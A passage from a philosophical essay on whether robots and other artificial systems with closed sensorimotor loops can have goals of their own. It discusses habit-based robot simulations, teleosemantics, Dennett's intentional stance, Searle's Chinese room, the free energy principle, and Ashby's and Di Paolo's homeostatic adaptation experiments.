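They then gave a robot two wheels and two light sensors, and trained it for 100 time units with controllers based on Braitenberg's vehicles. Two of the controllers made it approach a lamp and a third made it turn away. Every 50 units they moved it to a random place. The robot kept approaching or avoiding the lamp for longer than the training nodes would have stayed effective without reinforcement, so the behavior was renewing the structure that produced it.

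In the last experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They scattered 5,000 nodes along random walks through its sensorimotor space and released it from many starting points. It settled into repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one, the robot traced a square with rounded corners around the lamp. All five kept this robot near the lamp, while robots with other random nodes developed habits that kept them away from it. Not every habit lasted. One robot circled tightly, drifting nearer the lamp on each turn, until it reached sensor readings at which other nodes took over.

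The robot trained to approach the lamp behaves much like Braitenberg's vehicle. Switching off the lamp leaves the vehicle's wires as they were, but the robot's habit depends on sensor readings that no longer occur, so the habit's nodes lose weight and some other pattern may replace it. The lamp is therefore good for the habit in a thin sense. It is harder to say that the lamp is good for the robot, which will carry out the replacement just as readily. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency, and say they have not studied in detail how a habit might adapt to threats. The pull towards familiar states is not adaptivity in the stricter sense, because no separate mechanism monitors whether the habit is in danger.

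### A network that learns without a reward

Critics complained that such models were too simple to explain intelligent behavior, and Woolford and Egbert responded by giving a robot a network of five habit-forming units. One unit controls the motor at a time and hands over to another when sensor readings meet a set condition, such as contact with an object. The program strengthens movements that lead to the expected handovers and weakens those that disrupt them.

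The robot's task was to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, with no reward for doing so. Circles came back into view sooner if the robot caught them, and diamonds came back sooner if it avoided them. A late return disrupted the sequence of handovers. Over 64 runs, the robots caught 37 percent of the first 20 circles and 97 percent of the last 20, and their success at avoiding diamonds rose from 76 to 99 percent. When Woolford and Egbert swapped the delays, the robots learned to catch diamonds and avoid circles.

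Keeping a pattern of behavior intact can therefore take the place of a reward signal. But this doesn't make the goal the robot's own, because Woolford and Egbert chose the units, the links and the conditions for handing over. They say they engineered the match between what the network requires and what the task requires, and they compare their role to that of evolution and development in animals. A bigger problem is that the program fixes the links, so the robot's standard of success comes from maintaining a network that none of its mistakes can destroy. In the 2014 model the robot can lose a habit but has no mechanism for protecting it, whereas sensorimotor autonomy requires both precariousness and regulation in the same system.

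### Goals and failure

Neither simulation explains how a network of habits gives rise to a particular goal, such as getting a drink. Barandiaran and Rama reject the simple answer that a goal is an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move and to which it returns after small disturbances. On that view, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the final goal of every animal would be to die. People also stop pursuing a goal once they have reached it, whereas a system stays at its attractor, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl.

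They prefer to picture a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, which changes shape under the ball's weight. A goal is like a temporary slope in the sheet that makes some movements easier than others, and the sheet changes shape again when the agent reaches the goal. Shaping the sheet is part of being an agent, so the agent is not the ball.

These goals form a heterarchy, a hierarchy with cross-connections between its levels. The upkeep of the whole organization of habits is at the top, and single movements are at the bottom. Barandiaran and Rama describe a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favorite glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can look for the drink in the refrigerator, a shop or a café. If all of these fail, the guest has to give up on ginger ale and find another way to feel at home at the party.

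On their account, behavior is teleological only if it starts in relation to a goal, can adjust to disturbances and obstacles, and ends in a way that depends on whether the agent has reached the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note bends down in order to pick it up, but was not walking in order to find it. The agent moves on if it succeeds, and otherwise adjusts its method, tries another or turns to a different goal that fits the rest of its life. Repeating the same movement forever counts against having a goal, unless the goal itself calls for repetition, as in knocking on a door.

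The thermostat in the freezing room does badly on this test, because it has no other way to warm the room and runs the heater at full power all winter. An engineer could add a second heater and a rule for shutting down when both heaters fail. The improved device would pass more of the behavioral tests, and Barandiaran and Rama would have to rely on their other requirement, that a goal belong to a precarious network of schemes that makes up the agent's identity. Only this requirement addresses whose goal a system is pursuing, since the tests just help show whether it is pursuing one.

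### Why infants search in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget found in infants between about 8 and 12 months old. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. More trials at A make this A-not-B error more likely, and older infants make it only after a longer delay.

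Piaget took the error as a sign that infants have an incomplete concept of objects. Barandiaran and Rama follow Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who explain it as a competition between the motor memory of earlier reaches to A and the short-term memory of the toy at B. In support of this explanation, infants don't reliably make the error when they only have to look, and they do better if they stand up for the trials at B. Infants who have learned to reach to their left for A also succeed if someone moves them to the other side of the table, because B is now on their left. Knowledge of where the toy is should not depend so much on posture or on which arm movement the infant has practiced.

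Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the error is a failure of coordination. The infant looks at B but reaches for A, so the two schemes do not work together to get the toy. The goals also conflict, since the habit of reaching for A tends only to repeat itself.

Barandiaran and Rama point to what happens afterwards to show that the failure matters to the infant. Infants look at other people more right after searching in the wrong place, as if something unexpected had happened. Many repeat the error for five to seven trials and then correct it, while others get frustrated and give up. The best evidence that an infant wanted the toy would be going straight to B after finding nothing at A. Barandiaran and Rama found almost no published research on this, though experimental psychologists told them it sometimes happens.

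The analysis is less successful at explaining why the reach to A is a *mistake*. The reach succeeds by the standard of the habit but fails as a search for the toy. Barandiaran and Rama would decide which standard counts by looking at the infant's whole organization of habits, but missing one toy hardly endangers it. They even cite research suggesting that such errors help infants develop flexible behavior, in which case the reach to A may benefit the whole organization. They reply that the norms of development can differ from the norms of a single action. This is reasonable, but it means that we cannot identify the error by asking whether the reach helps maintain the whole network of habits. The infant's surprise and later corrections are a better guide, but a theorist who thinks infants represent hidden objects can appeal to them too.

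Barandiaran and Rama reserve the term "intentional agency" for agents that can reorganize their own goals, for example by committing to one or changing their priorities. They think infants who make the error may not fully have this control. If the term instead means acting for one's own goals in a world that matters to the agent, it is closer to what they call teleological behavior, which they attribute to these infants.

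### Addictions and whirlpools

A theory that treats self-sustaining habits as a source of norms seems to imply that smoking is good. Smoking sustains itself about as well as any habit does, since each cigarette makes the next more likely and smokers arrange breaks and friendships around it.

The habit-based view implies only that cigarettes are good for the habit. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm its host, as a parasite can. Addiction even supports their view in one respect, because a cigarette can matter a great deal to someone whose body would be better off without it. This is hard to explain if all concerns derive from metabolism.

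The network is supposed to explain why addiction is usually bad for the person as well, since it drives out other habits, such as running or seeing friends who don't smoke. But a heroin user's friends, work and daily routes may all fit around the drug. These habits would then support one another and treatment would break them up, so by the network's standard the treatment is the threat. Yet many heroin users want to stop. A defender of the network account can attribute that wish to the body's needs or to habits the drug has not displaced. A robot without a metabolism could have only the second kind of reason. It might still have goals of its own, but they could be ones nobody would wish on it.

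Whirlpools raise a more basic doubt about habits, as the candle flame did about self-production. A whirlpool keeps its shape while the water flows, but nobody thinks it is an agent. Egbert and Barandiaran themselves compare habits to Bénard cells, regular patterns of flow in a heated liquid that disappear when the heating stops. If a habit is like that, it is unclear why having one should bring a robot closer to agency.

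The best reply is that a network of habits, unlike a whirlpool, has alternatives. If a rock blocks the flow, the whirlpool cannot switch to another process that would restore it, but a runner with a damaged knee may take up swimming and so keep the early mornings and the training partners. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports a similar answer from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee: an autonomous system can select between alternatives. This reply doesn't support the case for the single habit in the 2014 simulation, which is closer to the whirlpool than to the runner.

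Tomczyk argues that an autonomous agent can meet the three enactive conditions for agency without being alive, and gives as examples groups of people and systems made up of a person and a device. But Tomczyk also says that both kinds of system meet the conditions because their living members are autopoietic. The examples therefore support the claim that an agent as a whole need not be alive, but they don't show whether some part of it must be.

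### Habits stored in software

The habits in the 2014 simulation fade because the program subtracts 1 from each weight per unit of time. If a programmer removes that subtraction, a habit no longer needs practice to last. Pausing the program leaves the weights unchanged, and a saved copy can restore the habit a year later. Jonas said that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, and the same seems true of these habits.

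Egbert and Barandiaran have a partial answer, because they take a habit to include the repeated movement and the surroundings that make it possible, as well as the nodes. A saved file is therefore not a habit. Some living things can also stop and restart. Dried tardigrades, which are animals about a millimeter long or less, can revive after years without detectable metabolism. If a tardigrade can have concerns despite such a pause, then a pause should not rule out concerns in a program.

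The objection that the decay term could be deleted is harder to answer. A cell's membrane decays because of its chemistry, and no one can stop that by editing a line of code. A person's habits also fade at a rate the person did not set, which depends on genes and brain chemistry, and a defender might point to this similarity. But the brain is living tissue that needs constant upkeep, so a human habit depends on something that is itself precarious, while the simulated habit depends on a computer that stores high and low weights equally well.

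This objection is convincing against the simulation but not against habits in machines generally. Engineers might build a robot whose connections physically deteriorate unless use renews them, as muscles do. Its habits could then fade without any code to make them fade. For ordinary software, a defender has to argue that the decay is real while the program runs and that it doesn't matter who put it there. Degenaar and O'Regan, who allow a designer to fix all of a system's aims, could accept this argument. Enactivists who follow Jonas would find it harder to accept, since he holds that an organism has concerns because it really can cease to exist.

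### Whether some organizations of loops are enough

A habit consists of a sensorimotor loop and a slower process by which running the loop strengthens what produces it. The torpedo and Braitenberg's vehicle lack the slower process, since their wiring stays the same however often they reach their targets. If a system had enough habits that depended on one another, and regulated its behavior to keep them going, it would keep itself in existence by its own activity and so meet the third premise of the argument drawn from Jonas without having a metabolism.

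On this view, a sensorimotor loop is not enough for intentional agency by itself, but some organizations of loops are. That would contradict Froese and Ziemke's claim that the goals of "any system of this sensorimotor type" come from outside, but not their requirement of constitutive autonomy, which is not limited to metabolism. It is still hard to say where the self-generating unit ends. A basketball player's habits, for example, depend on a ball, a court and other players. Defenders can answer that the unit consists of whichever processes depend on one another, wherever they are, but they then have to explain why the court supports the agent without being part of it.

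Like the metabolic view, the sensorimotor view has to explain why anything would matter to a system just because it maintains itself. Someone who doubts that a bacterium has concerns will also doubt that a network of habits does. But someone who accepts that self-maintenance gives a bacterium concerns needs a reason to deny the same of habits. The fact that only a living body can die isn't enough, because a way of life can also end. The sensorimotor view even explains some cases better. It can explain why an owner would still matter to a dog whose body never wore out, since the dog's days would still be organized around the owner.

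The dog, the smoker and Kohler's volunteers all have a metabolism as well as habits, so none of them shows that habits alone would be enough. A robot could show this only if it could really lose its habits and changed its behavior to preserve them, and neither of the simulated robots meets both conditions.

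## Views that locate intentionality in history, interpretation, computation or biology

The metabolic and habit-based accounts explain a system's goals by how it currently keeps itself going. Other philosophers give more weight to how a system came about, how well we can predict it, what it computes or what it is made of. These views imply different answers about whether a robot in a closed sensorimotor loop is an intentional agent.

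### Selection and error

Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In northern waters the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up into the oxygen and die. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this case to ask why swimming up counts as a mistake, since the magnets are doing what they always do.

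Teleosemantics explains intentionality by appealing to history. Ruth Millikan, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1984, begins with the biological notion of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts left descendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* entry, such theories hold that the content of a mental state depends on functions. Their proponents usually understand a thing's function as what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

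Millikan looks at the parts of an organism that use a signal and asks what had to be true for those parts to do their job in the past. Swimming in the direction their magnets pointed helped the bacterium's ancestors survive when that direction led to less oxygen. The signal is therefore about oxygen, and it is false when the bacterium is beside the bar magnet.

The theory's main attraction is that it explains error. If a signal were about whatever causes it, it could never be wrong, because anything that triggered it would be part of what it was about.

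On this theory, whether the sensor readings of Braitenberg's vehicle are about anything depends on where the vehicle came from. If a storm had thrown the parts together, the readings would be about nothing, however reliably the vehicle reached the lamp. The readings could be about lamps if a workshop had kept copying the vehicle's wiring pattern because it took vehicles to lamps. The loop still matters, because selection can favor a mechanism only for its effects, but a loop without the right history is not enough.

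*The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* notes that the vast majority of the theory's supporters base functions on history in this way. They must therefore say that the swampman, an accidental duplicate of a living man, has no thoughts about anything when he first appears. Millikan accepts this, though many philosophers find it hard to believe.

### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin keep Millikan's appeal to selection but think it explains less than she supposed. Froese's (2014) review of their 2013 book, *Radicalizing Enactivism*, illustrates their argument with tree rings. The number of rings varies with the tree's age, so someone who knows this can work out how old the tree is. But the rings are not a claim about its age and cannot be true or false. Hutto and Myin conclude that the natural world contains plenty of such correlations but no ready-made content for a brain to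 pick up and process.

They think selection can still explain a simpler kind of intentionality. Frogs snap at small dark moving things because this fed their ancestors. A frog is therefore directed at its prey without representing it as a fly. When it snaps at a pellet an experimenter has thrown, its response misses its target, which is prey, but the frog has not believed anything false. On this view, content that can be true or false comes later, with language and other public symbols.

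This account makes intentionality fairly easy to have. Froese says that Hutto and Myin describe the movements of simple robots and the behavior of insects in almost interchangeable terms. He objects that they explain basic minds by an organism's interests without explaining why the organism has interests. Autopoietic enactivists can answer that the organism's self-production makes it an individual with something to lose.

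Hutto and Myin could reply that an organism's interests are whatever selection favored, but selection can favor behavior that works against self-maintenance. A male honeybee dies when he mates, so selection favors his flight to the queen even though succeeding kills him. He certainly seems to be pursuing the queen, and selection explains this much better than metabolism does.

### Evolved and trained machines

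If selection is what matters, a machine can have the right history. The connections of the hunger and thirst units in Parisi's simulated robots came from artificial evolution, in which a program copied the more successful controllers into the next generation. A person chose what counted as success, but that gives a supporter of teleosemantics little reason to exclude the robots. Shepherds also chose which traits to breed for when they bred sheepdogs to round up sheep, and a sheepdog's perceptions are still about sheep.

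Like selection, training keeps changes that improve a score, although it adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because it is sensitive to the effects of a system's outputs. In supervised learning, a program learns to produce the output marked as correct, such as the name that goes with a face. In reinforcement learning, it acts and learns which actions bring rewards. The resulting system exploits how its outputs affect its later inputs. On this view, a closed loop matters as the setting in which the system learned.

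Language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, are a harder case. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that a model's internal states can be about the world even if the model has no body. The states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them that function.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, replies that a language model's initial training selects for tracking which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning selects for tracking what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. A model's connection to the world, by contrast, comes from the people who rate its answers.

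If every text in the model's training data put a certain city on the wrong coast, training would favor the wrong location, which suggests that it selects for agreement with the texts. But a schoolchild whose books all contained the same mistake would learn it too, and the child's belief would still be about that city. The critics therefore have to explain what connects the child's words to the city and why nothing similar could connect the model's words to it.

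Froese rejects any appeal to selection. He says it doesn't matter whether artificial evolution produced a robot's behavior, because only present processes can explain how an organism responds to anything. This objection doesn't apply to Millikan, because she uses history to explain what a response is for, not how it is produced.

The objection is stronger if it concerns what matters to a system now. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and that taste now harms many people. Similarly, one of Parisi's robots might have signals that are about food because of how its ancestors fared, even though missing the next piece would not harm it. Teleosemantics may then be right about intentionality and still not settle whether the robot is an intentional agent.

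### Goals as patterns that help us predict

Daniel Dennett doubted that there is any deeper fact about whether a system really has goals. He distinguished three stances people can take to predict what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the physical stance and calculate the currents in its circuits. If they had the program, they could take the design stance and work out what the computer was built to do next. In practice, players take the intentional stance. They assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, so they expect it to capture an undefended queen.

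For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and extensively. The stance must also let us predict things we couldn't already predict without it. Supposing that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't meet this requirement, because we already knew it would stay there.

Dennett thought that goals are real patterns in behaviour rather than mere fictions. Suppose someone could calculate the path of every particle in a city, and so knew exactly where a commuter would be at seven this evening. That person might still miss that she would have got home by another route if her usual station had been closed. We see this pattern only by treating her as wanting to get home.

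On this view a thermostat has goals only in a very thin sense. Dennett pointed out that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so very little about it concerns the temperature of a room. If an engineer gave it more ways of sensing and warming the room, its internal workings would fit fewer and fewer other jobs. Dennett saw no point at which the device would suddenly begin to represent the room. Braitenberg's vehicle is near the bottom of the same scale, since it would drive towards loudspeakers if its light sensors were replaced with microphones.

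Dennett also argued against the distinction between an agent's own goals and goals given to it from outside. In his thought experiment, a person who wants to be frozen and revived in the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to protect their capsule until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and over the centuries it may form plans its builder never thought of. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals still belong only to its builder because it was built to preserve them, then human goals belong to our genes, because our bodies evolved to preserve those genes. He concluded that human goals are also derived, and that this does not make them any less real.

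The comparison has a weakness, because you had a purpose before you built the robot, but genes have no purposes from which human goals could derive. An enactivist could agree that the robot has goals of its own, but on the grounds that it has kept itself going for centuries.

Dennett's test removes the need for a sharp line, and it fits the way people decide whether something is an agent. But whose goal a system pursues still depends, for him, on which description works. This helps little with the vehicle that keeps itself pressed against a lamp and also keeps its motors running fast, because treating either result as the goal predicts the same movements. Dennett accepted that two interpretations may work equally well, and that no further fact then determines which is right. Enactivists cannot accept this about living things, because they think starvation is bad for a bacterium whether or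 not anyone finds it useful to say so.

### Computers with enactive autonomy

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* that a computer can have the kind of autonomy that enactivists find in the nervous system, even though computers seem to be the clearest examples of systems that outsiders control, since a program takes in data, follows instructions and returns a result. Their example is a physical Turing machine, a device whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules.

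Alan Turing based his machine on a person calculating on paper, so Villalobos and Dewhurst treat the tape as the machine's environment. What the head writes and where it moves affect what it reads next, just as an animal's movements affect what it senses. An engineer could only open this loop by making the machine read one tape and write on another, like putting a thermostat's sensor in one house and its radiator in the next.

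Enactivists also say that the environment does not instruct an autonomous system, which responds in its own way. Villalobos and Dewhurst reply that the symbol 0 does not instruct a Turing machine either, because a machine with different rules would respond to it differently. They take this idea from Maturana, who applied it to every physical system. A light touch changes the state of a phone but not of a marble table, because the two are made differently. Phones and marble tables share this property, so having it does not show that a computer or an animal is an agent.

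That leaves precariousness, which means that a system's processes depend on one another for support. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes where to find more of it, so its computation and its energy supply depend on each other. They claim only that this makes a precarious computer conceivable, not that it would have purposes.

If precariousness requires only that processes would stop without each other, a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger may qualify, because its computing and charging depend on each other. But its wheels and circuits don't depend on either process, so a flat battery doesn't damage them. Enactivists can exclude the robot by requiring that a system's parts, as well as its activities, depend on its continuing to run.

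### Whether a closed loop points anywhere

Villalobos also used the idea of a closed loop against enactivism in *Living systems*, an article with Dave Ward in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. *Living systems* compares an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, with a circle, which has none of these. Villalobos and Ward think that a sensorimotor loop is like the circle, and that nothing in the loop itself makes the organism directed at its environment. The organism appears to us to be directed because we observe it from the part of the loop between its muscles and its senses.

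Thompson's answer, as Villalobos and Ward present it, is that an organism's body makes some things in its surroundings matter and others not, as a bacterium's metabolism makes sugar count as food. They respond that many other things are also selective. A candle flame needs oxygen but does not react with argon, and the water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the tea bag. If neither a closed loop nor selectivity on its own makes a system directed at anything, enactivists have to explain why the two together would.

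This is a good argument against treating a loop as sufficient for agency, but it exaggerates how alike the parts of a loop are. If someone opens a window in a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat brings the temperature back to 20. If someone turns the dial down to 18, the room settles at 18 and the dial stays where it is. The loop changes the air to match the dial, not the other way around, whatever the observer's point of view. A closed loop can therefore have a direction, though that direction may still matter only to the thermostat's owner.

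Villalobos and Ward also decline to discuss adaptivity, which Di Paolo had added to self-production, so their criticism applies mainly to versions of enactivism that leave adaptivity out.

### Functionalism beyond the brain

Michael Wheeler, whom Dreyfus had criticized for keeping internal representations, argues that functionalism fits the view that the mind can extend beyond the brain. He reasons that if a mental state depends on its role and not on its material, then whether it is inside the skull should not matter either. A notebook that does the job of someone's memory could be part of that person's mind. By the same reasoning, a robot's mind could include its controller, its body and the objects it relies on, and none of these would have to be alive.

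Wheeler also suspects that Maturana and Varela's theory confines the mind to the organism, a suspicion that Froese calls "not entirely unfounded". Froese nevertheless thinks enactivists must reject functionalism. He follows Di Paolo, who argues that no functional description could capture precariousness, because precariousness consists in the impermanence of whatever material the system is made of.

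This rules out a functionalism that ignores what happens to the material over time, but not one that requires each part to decay unless the others renew it. Many materials decay, and the requirement isn't specific to proteins and fats. A functionalist like Wheeler could add this precariousness to the list of conditions and still allow an artificial agent.

### Staying in expected states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to living things and beyond. It begins with the fact that anything that lasts keeps to a small range of the states it could be in. Fish stay in water, and human body temperature stays near 37 degrees. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of a sensory state *s* for a system of a given kind, then

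surprisal = −ln *p*(*s*)

Surprisal is high when a state is improbable, whether or not anyone feels surprised. A system usually cannot calculate it, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. According to the principle, it instead minimizes a quantity that is never lower than the surprisal, called free energy:

*F* = Σ *q*(*h*) ln [*q*(*h*) / *p*(*h*, *s*)]

Here *h* is a hidden cause in the environment, *q*(*h*) is the probability that the system's internal state assigns to it, and *p*(*h*, *s*) is the probability, in the system's model, that *h* and the sensory state *s* occur together.

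An imaginary cell has a model that gives a probability of 0.9 to being in sugary water and 0.1 to being in poor water. Its sensor reads "sweet" nine times out of ten in sugary water and one time out of ten in poor water. The sensor now reads "bland". If the cell still assigns 0.9 to sugary water, its free energy is 2.08. If it lowers that probability to 0.5, the best estimate given the reading, its free energy drops to 1.71. Friston uses "perception" to mean changing an estimate to fit the senses in this way. The cell can reduce its free energy further, to 0.20, by swimming until the sensor reads "sweet", which Friston calls active inference.

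In this example the cell's expectation works as a preference. If a programmer swaps the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the model, the same equation drives the cell away from sugar. The principle explains how a system reaches the states it expects, but not where those expectations come from.

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese try to combine the free energy principle with enactivism. They accept that the principle applies to two pendulum clocks on a beam, since we can describe each clock as inferring the movement of the other. They call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system chooses between sequences of actions by comparing the free energy it expects from each. It favors actions that lead to preferred states or reduce its uncertainty.

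Their example is a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It tumbled as long as it was learning something from tumbling, and swam straight ahead when it expected to find more food that way.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese conclude that reducing expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's intrinsic norm. They also think that models that do this could describe sensorimotor autonomy, the self-maintenance of a network of habits. But they leave open whether the simulated bacterium has any autonomy, because it has no material body and exchanges no energy with its surroundings. They admit that most existing models choose from a predefined list of actions, which avoids the problem of relevance instead of solving it. They think the free energy principle needs enactivism to explain meaning, and the swapped probabilities suggest that they are right.

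Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that enactivism and the free energy principle conflict. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, their main objection is that the principle describes a system as tending towards a steady state. A system in a steady state can keep moving, but the share of time it spends in each condition no longer changes, and its history eventually stops affecting it. Living things do not just return to their usual conditions, since a caterpillar that did so would never become a butterfly. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer hold that an adaptive act also changes how the organism works, so that it leaves a course that would end in its death.

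Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese reply that the steady state is an idealization. A real organism can depart from it for a time and still fit the model on average. This defends the model as a description of the long run, but it creates a problem for their project. If adaptive acts happen during the departures, a model that averages them out omits what it was meant to describe. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, offers a more promising answer, which is that a newer version of the principle applies to whole paths through a system's possible states and does not assume a steady state.

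The free energy principle separates a system from its surroundings by a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside passes. *The Problem of Meaning* discusses critics who point out that a cell makes its membrane, whereas the mathematics does not require a system to make its blanket. A modeler can draw one around a pendulum, so the principle cannot by itself show that a robot is an individual with goals of its own.

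### Searle's robot

The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion about robots with a different argument. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. People outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese, but Searle would not understand a word. He argued that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running the right program.

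Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and motorized limbs. Searle replied that he could take the computer's place there as well. Some of the characters he received would now come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the robot's arms, but he would not know this. The sensors and motors would only give him more symbols to handle. He added that his critics had conceded his main point, because they no longer claimed that a program alone was enough.

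Searle aims his reply at robots that run programs. Braitenberg's vehicle has two wires and no symbols, so there is no program for him to carry out. Someone could sit inside it and set the motors from a table of numbers, but that would add symbols to a machine that worked without them.

The reply is also incomplete when the robot does run a program, because Searle's ignorance shows only that one part of the robot does not understand. In the original case, he answered this objection by supposing that he memorized all the rules and worked outdoors, so that he became the whole system. Harnad pointed out that this answer does not work for a robot, because a camera's response to light is not symbol manipulation. To become the whole robot, Searle would have to do the seeing himself, and he could then hardly claim not to know what the symbols were connected to.

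Searle's verdict on robots therefore depends on his view that brains produce intentionality through their particular causal powers, much as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis. He thought that a computer simulation of a brain would not produce thought, just as a simulation of a storm does not make anything wet. He accepted that a machine built with the same causal powers, perhaps from different chemicals, could think.

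Enactivists agree with Searle that people supply the meaning of a program's symbols, and that adding sensors and motors does not change this. They also agree that living things do something that a formal description leaves out. But Searle located this activity in the brain, and he thought that a brain kept alive in a vat could have the same beliefs as one in a body, so for him intentionality does not even require a sensorimotor loop. Enactivists, however, think that meaning depends on a whole organism dealing with its surroundings.

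Searle and the enactivists also disagree about bacteria. Searle held that a state is intentional only if it is conscious or could become so, which means a bacterium can have intentional states only if it can be conscious. Enactivists attribute sense-making to bacteria because of how bacteria maintain and regulate themselves. The enactivist criterion gives engineers a definite goal, whereas Searle never specified which of the brain's causal powers matter. Many enactivists would accept a robot as an agent if it continually produced its own parts and acted to stay alive, but Searle would still ask whether it could be conscious.

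## Experiments with simulated agents that regulate their own loops

A robot that produced its own parts and acted to stay alive would satisfy many enactivists, but researchers can study the second ability without the first. They give a simulated agent a finished body, choose an internal quantity for it to keep within limits, and interfere with its senses to see whether it recovers. Froese and Ziemke's design principle for adaptivity allows such imposed limits. Most of the experiments draw on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist who published *Design for a Brain* in 1952.

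### Ashby's second feedback

Ashby wanted to explain how a kitten learns to sit at a comfortable distance from a fire, though at first it may walk straight up to the coals. The kitten must keep its essential variables, such as its skin temperature, within limits to survive, but Ashby assumed that it inherits no rule about fires.

Ashby proposed that the kitten has two feedback loops. The first is its ordinary sensorimotor loop, and the second runs from the essential variables to the settings of the first. While the variables stay within bounds, the settings stay the same. When a variable leaves its bounds, the settings change at random until the variable returns. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

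Ashby built the homeostat to show that a system can regain stability by trying new settings until one works. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current the unit sent to the others. If a magnet swung too far from the center, a stepping switch gave its unit a new setting from a random list of 25. The four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection, the magnets swung out of range, and the switches moved on until they reached a combination that brought the magnets back.

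In the notation used earlier for the sensorimotor loop, Ashby's idea adds a setting *w* to the agent's equation and a rule for changing it:

a′ = A(a, s(e′), w)

w′ = w if *v* is within its bounds, and a new random setting otherwise

Here *v* is the essential variable. Suppose Braitenberg's vehicle needs light but has uncrossed wires, so it turns away from every lamp. Its sensorimotor loop is working perfectly, but each correction takes it further from the light. It can recover only if something detects the shortage of light and changes the wiring. Di Paolo concludes that a single loop is not enough even for adaptation, let alone for an agent to have its own goals.

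This conclusion is about how a system is organized, not how many loops it has, because the number of loops depends on how we describe the system. If we treat *a* and *w* as one larger internal state, the equations have the same form as those of any closed sensorimotor loop. An ultrastable system differs from other closed loops because part of its state stays fixed until a particular quantity leaves its bounds.

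Froese and Ziemke regard Ashby's random changes as an early proof that behavior can look intelligent without an equally intelligent mechanism behind it. But the search is blind, so if one setting in a hundred works, the system needs about a hundred attempts on average, and its essential variable may be out of bounds the whole time. A kitten could not learn about fire this way if every failed attempt burned it badly.

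### A robot with swapped sensors

In 2000 Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, combined Ashby's idea with simulated evolution. His simulated robot has two wheels and two light sensors, and its task is to approach a lamp and stay close to it. A network of eight neurons controls it, with a connection from every neuron to every other. Each neuron follows the equation

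τᵢ × (rate of change of yᵢ) = −yᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + Iᵢ

zⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−yⱼ − bⱼ))

A neuron's activity *y* fades at a speed set by τ unless something sustains it. Each neuron receives signals from the others, multiplied by the connection's strength *w*, and two of the neurons also receive an input *I* from the light sensors. The second line converts activity into a firing rate *z* between 0 and 1, and the bias *b* makes a neuron easier or harder to excite.

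The connections into a neuron change only while that neuron is firing too fast or too slowly. The firing rates therefore serve as Ashby's essential variables, and the connection strengths as the settings. Unlike the homeostat's switches, the connections change by evolved rules.

During evolution, each robot had to approach six lights, one after another. Its score depended on reaching them and on keeping its neurons within their permitted range. Di Paolo then picked the robots that kept reaching lights in much longer series and swapped their left and right sensors, a change that had never occurred during evolution. At first they could no longer approach the lights, and in most cases their neurons left the permitted range, which set off changes in the connections. About half of the long-term stable runs recovered after long periods of failure. Robots also recovered from large changes to the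 strength of their motors and sensors.

The rules for changing a connection contain no information about lights. A robot can recover because evolution favored networks whose neurons stay in range while the robot approaches a light. In some of these networks, the neurons also leave that range when the robot loses the light. The connections then keep changing until the neurons return to range, which is likely to happen when the robot is approaching lights again.

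People who wear goggles that swap left and right also turn and reach the wrong way at first. A reflex normally keeps the view steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head, but with reversed vision it makes the blurring worse. In volunteers who wore reversing prisms for up to 27 days, this reflex shrank to almost nothing in about a week and then grew again in the opposite direction.

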